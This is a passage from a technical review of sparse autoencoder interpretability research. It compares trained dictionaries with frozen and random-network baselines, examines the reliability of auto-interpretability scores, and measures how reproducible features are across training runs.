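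In a language model the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that share parts of the same features overlap more. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Predictions of labelled concepts from a few latents were also best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The minimum is broad in some layers, so the measure is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the correct one.

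### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues ask what a dictionary should find if it is too small to hold every feature. They assume that a network builds its activations from M directions, called atoms, with at most K active at a time, and that any 2K atoms are far enough from linear dependence. If every combination of K atoms occurs in sufficiently varied proportions, no dictionary, however large, can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active directions. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions on some inputs. The atoms are therefore the only efficient exact description, which is a stronger result than uniqueness for a fixed M and K.

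For smaller dictionaries that fit only approximately, they prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m directions whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. The theorem requires the right sparsity, and each atom must sometimes be active without any given other one. It is also weak in absolute terms. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so a dictionary of 10,000 directions is sure to contain only about 100 atoms even if C is as small as 1. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction.

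The theory predicts that many directions in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

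The theory also predicts that a general feature that seems to split into specific ones as SAEs grow will return in still larger SAEs. This happened for a feature for words starting with "a", which became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then easier again. But this dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest. Too low an L0 may therefore be the main cause of the splitting, as *Sparse but Wrong* would suggest.

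These results count against the view that SAE directions are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the directions are atoms, because frequent topics in the texts could produce the same persistent directions.

### Are synthetic features too simple?

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their planted features are independent, while features in real networks are correlated. They argue that if three of four SAE types fail even in this simple setting, realistic data can only be harder. *Sparse but Wrong* partly supports this argument by showing that correlations cause additional errors.

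The reply depends on the synthetic problem being easier in every other respect, which is doubtful. One measure of crowding is the largest absolute cosine between each direction and any other, averaged over all directions. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.35. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use a value of 0.15 for their synthetic data and estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion features to reach it. If this estimate is right, the directions planted by Korznikov and colleagues interfere with one another much more than those in a real model.

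SynthSAEBench is a better test of the objection. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are active only when a more general "parent" feature is, and features are also correlated in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on it with k, the target number of active latents, set to 20 and to 100. They measured recovery as the average cosine between each true direction and its closest match in the SAE. Random directions would score about 0.13.

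| SAE type | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The main finding holds with the added structure, where an explained variance of 0.89 can go with an average cosine below 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success with independent features an artifact of the simple setting, because TopK SAEs on real activations barely outperform versions with parts frozen at random values. But TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that the features' independence is not the whole explanation.

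The ranking of the other types is less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK, found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on the same benchmark despite their poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues found that they recovered features worst. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so conclusions about which SAE type finds real features may depend on how carefully researchers tuned each one.

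SynthSAEBench also shows that a stronger encoder can make reconstruction more misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs that used matching pursuit as their encoder reconstructed activations well without learning the true features. These SAEs can exploit small accidental overlaps between features.

When the true features are known, researchers can test the evaluation metrics as well as the SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds three deliberately bad SAEs to the comparison, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions. It also adds an oracle that has 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. A metric that measures feature recovery should rank the oracle first and the random SAEs last.

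## Freezing the dictionary or the network at random values

An SAE is trained on hundreds of millions of activations, so it can easily beat a set of untrained random directions. Two stronger controls also include training. Researchers can hold part of an SAE at random values and train the rest, which shows how much the learned values of that part contribute. They can also train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights, which shows how much of the result depends on what the network learned. Both controls do surprisingly well on the standard measures.

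### How language models score latents

Both controls cast doubt on the auto-interpretability score. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 for single neurons. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. A second model receives the description with a set of new texts and predicts where the latent is active. The score is the agreement between these predictions and the latent's real activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the prediction step:

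- In simulation, the model predicts how active the latent is at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection, the model decides whether each text activates the latent at all.
- In fuzzing, the model judges which tokens within a text activate the latent.

Detection and fuzzing often use the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

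In their simulation test, Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 49 texts covering the whole range of a latent's activation strengths, to avoid judging the latent by its strongest activations alone. Claude then predicted the latent's activations for nine tokens in each of 60 new texts.

Language models use the descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shuffled the descriptions between latents, and the detection score fell from 0.803 to 0.504. But a high score does not show that a description applies to only one latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two latents with the same description, active on the same test texts, always get the same detection score. In its data, the ten most common descriptions covered 38.9% of the latents with a description.

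All three versions compute the score from only the latent's activations, which come from the encoder. They don't use the decoder direction, although many researchers treat a good score as evidence that the direction is meaningful.

### Three ways to freeze an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues, who had shown on synthetic data that good reconstruction can hide wrong directions, tested frozen SAEs on real activations. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per activation dimension and 500 million tokens of web text. Alongside each ordinary SAE they trained three restricted versions on the same data in the same order:

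- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns freely.
- The frozen encoder keeps every encoder row at its random starting value, so chance determines what each latent responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder direction turn, as long as its cosine with the random start stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

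The SAEs were compared on explained variance and three other measures. One was auto-interpretability, measured by detection. GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 random latents, then used the description to predict which of 100 test texts activated that latent. Half of the texts did, and the score was the share of correct predictions.

Single-latent probing measures how well one latent identifies a labelled concept, such as a text's language or topic, or a person's profession. For each concept, the benchmark finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

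The causal editing test, RAVEL, checks whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, it copies some latents from "Tokyo" into "Paris", using a trained mask to choose which ones. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

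These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Random start | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | isotropic | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | isotropic | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | covariance-matched | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
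| Frozen decoder | isotropic | 0.430 | – | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | isotropic | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder | covariance-matched | 0.112 | – | 0.609 | 0.400 |

The paper shows the missing auto-interpretability averages only in a chart, but it reports that about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results, including an explained variance of 0.578 for the covariance-matched frozen decoder.

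The results depend heavily on how the random directions are chosen. Covariance-matched directions helped the frozen decoder because they lie closer to the activations it has to reconstruct. They hurt the frozen encoder, probably because many encoder rows then follow the same high-variance axes, so they respond to the same inputs. The paper's main charts show each variant with whichever random initialization worked better for it.

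### Where the close matches come from

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the fully frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen one. The fully frozen decoder reached only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen one only 0.66 on probing. Choosing the best of several baselines for each measure favours the baselines.

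Reconstruction clearly separates the fully frozen decoder from a trained one. Of 73,728 isotropic directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 160 closest to a given activation have an average cosine of about 0.066 with it, and of about 0.0044 with one another. Their sum, suitably scaled, explains

160·0.0044 / (1 + 159·0.0044) ≈ 0.41

of the activation's variance. The isotropic frozen decoder reached 0.43. For Llama-3-8B the same calculation gives 0.30, and the isotropic frozen decoders reached 0.27 and 0.29. They therefore reconstruct about as well as random directions should, and the trained SAEs' much higher scores of 0.85 and 0.81 come from learning the directions.

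On probing, the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. This is weak evidence about decoder directions, because probing, like auto-interpretability, uses only the latents' activations, and the encoder can still learn which inputs should activate each latent when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant null for both measures, and it did worse. It still reached 0.638 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance.

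The gap between trained and frozen SAEs also grows when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. Accuracy was 0.849 for the trained SAE and 0.797 for the best frozen one. The frozen SAE therefore made about a third more errors, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the gap as only 6%.

Causal editing does depend on the decoder, but an edit that changed nothing would still score about 0.5, because it would never alter the target fact and would nearly always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly above that floor, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so close matches with them mean little. One frozen decoder on Llama scored 0.485 on causal editing even though it failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5.

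At layer 12, by contrast, the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.728 is well above the floor and as good as the trained SAE's.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is too little for the SAE to find real features. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature lies within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently.

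The calculation shows that no latent can align closely with a given feature, but a latent can still learn a large part of it. Suppose a feature's direction f is perpendicular to a latent's random start s. The latent can turn to

0.8s + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Several latents can also work together. If four latents with perpendicular starts all turn towards f and are equally active, their sum is 2.4f plus a random part of length 1.6, and its cosine with f is 0.83. With ten latents it is 0.92. The encoder can learn to activate them only on inputs with the feature.

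The paper's own test of the threshold suggests that the freedom to turn matters. All rows below are for the same layer and L0, with isotropic starts:

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
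| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested limits down to 18 degrees and emphasise how little the probing and editing scores changed. But the largest change comes between allowing no movement and allowing 18 degrees. Allowing 18 degrees closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the fully frozen and the trained SAE, and 75% of the gap in causal editing. Both measures therefore respond to learned directions, although each direction needs only a small learned component. Probing shows no such gain, as expected, because it does not use the decoder.

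This still leaves a serious problem for interpreting individual latents. At the 37-degree limit, random values account for 64% of a direction's squared length, yet the SAE matches a trained one on causal editing and nearly matches it on auto-interpretability, so neither score can show that a decoder direction is accurate. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point when they consider whether latents might be meaningful only as groups. When researchers label, steer and ablate latents one at a time, they assume that each direction means something by itself.

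They also suspect that ordinary SAEs learn in a similar way. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. This suggests that small adjustments to random directions can produce most of the reconstruction, though individual directions may only become accurate later in training.

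### How reliable the gaps are

With three training runs per variant, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The other comparisons do not show that the trained and frozen SAEs are equally good. Given the variation between runs, a difference in probing accuracy at layer 12 must be about 0.04 or 0.05 to be detectable with so few runs, and the headline gap is 0.03.

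The measures add noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated each evaluation five times on the same SAE. Scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 in single-latent probing, or 0.016 in auto-interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. A newer version of the probing benchmark uses 113 datasets instead of five and can resolve differences of 0.004, so it would be a better test of whether frozen decoders match trained ones. Two other measures in the same benchmark suite, which track how removing latents affects classifiers, can get worse as an SAE trains.

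Korznikov and colleagues propose that researchers who introduce a new type of SAE also train all three frozen versions, using a covariance-matched start for the frozen decoder and isotropic starts for the other two. The researchers should then run the new SAE and these baselines through every test they cite as evidence of real features, with several training runs where possible. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reading the gap between the SAE and its baselines separately on each measure instead of giving an overall pass or fail. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the protocol is practical at this scale. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs.

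### Other comparisons with random dictionaries

Some tests separate learned from random dictionaries more clearly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Makelov and others on sentences that a model has to complete with the correct one of two names. When they tried to control the model's choice by editing a few latents, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. This agrees with the RAVEL results for fully frozen decoders at layer 12.

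*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding items, such as entries in two knowledge graphs, and gave more weight to rare latents. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse, so the paper attributes the result to the learned latents. However, the control was not perfectly matched. It had about as many active latents on average as the SAE (122.6 against 127.8), but its median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

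A trained dictionary's advantage can depend on the strength of the baseline. On the ablation-based score in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. The paper concludes that most of the advantage comes from training the encoder. The advantage over the soft-frozen dictionary also depended on how tightly its decoder was constrained.

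Differences in sparsity can hide or create a gap in reconstruction error between trained and random SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that, in the image model DINOv2, trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with random decoders while using fewer active latents. Comparing only the reconstruction errors would understate the trained SAEs' advantage.

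### Networks that were never trained

A frozen SAE still gets its activations from a trained network. To test how much an SAE's results depend on that training, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model. This keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys what the network learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

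Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

The median auto-interpretability score, however, was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Single-token latents are easy to describe and predict, and the shuffled network had more of them. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher than those from the shuffled network, which scored about as well as ordinary neurons.

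A test of the latents' outputs did distinguish the trained network from the shuffled one. Claude used each description to judge which tokens the latent should make more likely. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for neurons and 0.50 (chance) for the shuffled network's latents. The SAE's training doesn't use the weights that turn the layer's activations into predictions. If a latent is active on Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely, that agreement has to come from the network, and there is no reason to expect it in a shuffled network.

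Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the control to models with many layers. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. They compared each trained network with four others:

- a network with new Gaussian weights throughout, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
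- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output matrix left in place
- the network as it was at the start of training
- the trained network with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs

The last of these removes any consistent link between a token and its vector, so it should produce latents that nobody can explain.

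### Which measures failed and which succeeded

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network and the three networks with random weights overlapped, while the scores for random embeddings stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the networks with random weights scored somewhat lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with model size.

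Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were also broadly similar for trained and random networks, though often far lower with random embeddings. Loss recovered cannot serve as a test here because a random network predicts text very badly whether it receives the original activations or the reconstructions.

Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer experiment as a case in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random networks. This is true for latents that respond to more than one token, but the median score across all latents was higher for the random network.

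The auto-interpretability score also did not reflect a change in the SAE itself. In Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time had clearly lower explained variance than the standard ones but similar auto-interpretability scores.

The measure that did reveal a difference was the entropy of each latent's activations over tokens. Let p(t) be token t's share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. Then

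H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, the average tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

Entropy alone does not distinguish the trained network from the random ones, because latents from the network with random embeddings also had high entropy. Their activations were spread over many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had lower scores.

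Examples from Pythia-6.9B show how a simple latent can get an impressive description. One latent from a random network was most active on the word "small" in all its top examples, and the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. Another responded to "tasks", and its description mentioned responsibilities and jobs in a professional context. Such descriptions can predict reasonably well which texts activate a latent, since most texts containing "small" contain an adjective of size. A list of these descriptions would make the random network seem to have learned concepts.

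### Why sparse structure can survive random weights

If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W leaves it a sparse sum. For example, if x = 3f₁ + 2f₇, then

Wx = 3(Wf₁) + 2(Wf₇)

The directions have changed, but the same two features are active with the same strengths. An SAE trained on Wx can recover the new directions and will appear to have found features in the random layer, although those features come from the input.

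Text is a sparse input even before the network is trained. Each position holds one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so its embedding is a sparse sum with a single active entry. The residual stream carries the embedding forward, and an SAE at a later layer can still find a direction for each common token. This fits the results for the network with random embeddings, where latents became unexplainable once each token no longer had a consistent vector. It also explains why random networks mostly produce single-token latents.

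Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed these vectors through an untrained two-layer network, along with control Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the planted data than the Gaussian data before the network was applied. Afterward, the difference nearly disappeared, so the random network had made even the Gaussian data suitable for sparse reconstruction. Word vectors trained on real text also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

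Heap and colleagues do not decide which explanation matters more in random transformers. Either way, good sparse reconstruction is not evidence that the network learned the directions. They also stress that SAEs may well capture more in trained networks than in random ones, and that their results show only that average scores can fail to reflect the difference.

### Tests that separate trained from random networks

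Karvonen and others trained SAEs on chess-playing networks and found much more of the game's structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful concepts in chess are less directly tied to the input than they are in text. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a particular concept, so a random network can preserve the concept by preserving the word. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, may not correspond to anything rare in the input.

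*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. It used raw coordinates instead of an SAE, searching for small groups that detect a concept. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the average score was 0.801 with trained weights and 0.608 with random ones, and none of the 175 candidates in the random network reached the threshold of 0.75. In the random version of Mistral 7B, 11 candidates did. A search without labels found only one candidate in 200 there, which responded to "widely", "itched" and "installed". The study attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projections.

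The same problem occurs outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) trained SAEs on a network that analyses jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It repeated every configuration on an untrained copy of the network and on activations with each coordinate shuffled independently. Standard SAE measures again failed to separate the trained network from the controls. The study therefore tested individual latents for an effect on the output, a match with known physical quantities and recurrence across training runs, while controlling the false discovery rate.

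Heap and colleagues call for better measures of how abstract a latent is. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes one based on how widely the influence on a latent's activation is spread across the positions in a text. Latents that depend on the wider context should score higher than those that depend only on the current token, and they did in 73% to 84% of pairs containing one of each. Among latents that others had used to block harmful requests, most of the effective ones scored low. These latents responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent.

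## Whether independent training runs find the same directions

SAE training starts from random values, so a researcher can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different random seed and check which directions both SAEs learn. A direction that appears in only one run depends on that run's starting values. Appearing in every run rules out that dependence, but the direction may still depend on something else the runs share.

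### Pairing the directions of two dictionaries

Latent 500 in one SAE has no relation to latent 500 in another, because the order of latents is arbitrary. The comparison has to start by pairing them up. The simplest method takes each direction in dictionary A and finds the direction in dictionary B with the highest cosine. The average of these cosines is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS(A, B) = mean over i of ( max over j of aᵢ·bⱼ )

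Several directions in A can have the same closest match in B. One-to-one matching instead pairs each direction in A with a different direction in B, choosing the pairs that maximize the average cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment exactly.

The two methods disagree if A has two versions of a direction that B has only once. Suppose the cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
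|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Every direction in A has a close match in B, so the MMCS is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85)/3 = 0.90. But a₁ and a₂ are both closest to b₁. The best one-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂, for an average of (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.85)/3 = 0.67. The MMCS also depends on which dictionary comes first. If we match each direction in B to its closest direction in A instead, the cosines are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, which also average 0.67 because nothing in A resembles b₃.

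The choice of matching method usually matters little when the SAEs are the same size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods matched almost the same latents, with an intersection over union of 0.978. One-to-one matching is much slower. EleutherAI, a research group, needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory for one such comparison of SAEs with 131,000 latents.

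A third kind of comparison correlates the activations of two latents, one from each SAE, on the same texts. This can reveal pairs that have similar decoder directions but respond to different inputs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired latents in an image model by decoder cosine and, separately, by their activations on 50,000 images. Both ways of pairing gave the same ranking of dictionary-learning methods by consistency.

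### What unrelated dictionaries score

Two dictionaries with nothing in common still have an MMCS above zero, because each direction gets to choose its best match among many. The chance level for reconstruction curves depends on the same effect. A standard Gaussian number exceeds t with probability below e^(−t²/2), so among n of them, fewer than n·e^(−t²/2) exceed t on average. This bound falls to 1 at t = √(2 ln n). Cosines with random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the closest of n has a cosine of at most about

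√(2 ln n / d)

For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with n = 73,728 and d = 2,304, this estimate is √(22.4/2,304), or 0.099. It is slightly high because it puts the largest of 73,728 standard Gaussian numbers at √22.4, about 4.7, when that maximum averages about 4.3. Using 4.3 gives 0.090. The MMCS averages over all 73,728 directions, so random variation largely cancels and two random dictionaries of this size would score very close to 0.09 every time. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the null score from the same kind of calculation and reports that it predicts the scores of simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%.

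Random directions score much higher in small spaces. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 16 directions in eight dimensions and scored SAEs by the average absolute cosine with the true directions, after one-to-one matching. TopK scored 0.97 and an SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. Sixteen unrelated random directions in eight dimensions would also score roughly 0.63, so the L1 result is little evidence of even partial recovery.

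The formula also assumes isotropic directions, but two dictionaries fitted to the same activations will both tend to follow the axes of high variance. If all the variance lay within 100 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions in that subspace would have a cosine of about 0.4. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different control, applying a random rotation to one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it and destroys its relation to the other. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. The rotation also destroys the dictionaries' shared alignment with high-variance axes, so a covariance-matched dictionary would be a harder test.

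### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting values. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across SAEs, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. According to EleutherAI, this threshold excludes more than 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree.

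By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Random directions in spaces of this size almost never reach 0.7, so both figures are far above chance, but most of each dictionary was specific to one run.

The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly with more runs. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, it was still about 35%. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight others. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

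Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but few latents were near the average. About 52% were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

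Many latents that failed to recur had good descriptions. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and a vague description about single characters. Latents found in more runs had higher scores on average, but the groups overlapped heavily. A researcher reading through a single SAE therefore could not tell which latents another run would replace. Such examples do not show that the network uses these directions, since SAEs on random networks also produce latents with good descriptions.

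### Width, sparsity and the type of SAE

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in SAEs with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. Lim and colleagues also found that overlap fell as the number of active latents rose, in SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. With 64 active latents, 64% of the dictionary recurred in both of two other runs, compared with 56% for 128 and 3% for 256. With 256, over two thirds of the latents were never active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred.

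The type of SAE also affects whether independent runs find the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at similar sparsity on GPT-2. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
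| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that reconstructed best were the least reproducible. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs did. They suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off creates more local optima where training can get stuck.

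Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed most between runs, with an average cosine of about 0.80 for TopK, and L1 SAEs agreed less. The conflict may be partly due to their measure, which averages over all latents, including those that are almost never active. The L1 SAEs had more of these. They also tuned each type for the highest agreement, whereas the other comparisons held sparsity roughly equal.

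An average cosine of 0.80 and a 42% share of latents in common differ less than they seem to, because they measure agreement differently. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, the average best cosine was 0.79, and 64% of latents recurred in both other runs. Paulo and Belrose's figure is lower partly because they required the encoder to agree too, and partly because their dictionary had twice as many latents as the one Song and colleagues used.

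### Reconstruction settles before the directions do

After short training, an SAE can reconstruct well but agree with other runs no better than chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every score with the value for random dictionaries. In low-compute runs on a stored set of activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of that value. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

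Liu tracked SAE training for longer, using a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113 and has 128-dimensional activations. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the MMCS between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, 2.44 times the score of random dictionaries.

On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of all widths tested reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score when trained for long enough. These ratios do not mean that they agreed better than the dictionaries for the arithmetic model, because the two models have different random scores. The random score in the arithmetic model is 0.73/2.44, or about 0.30, so even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times random. With 10,000 directions in the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, the random score would be about 0.12, and 4.5 times that is a cosine of only 0.54. Ratios to the random score are therefore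 useful for ruling out chance but not for comparing models of different sizes.

The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results on Gemma-2-2B:

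| SAE type | Activations | Same partner in both matchings | Shared (both cosines above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

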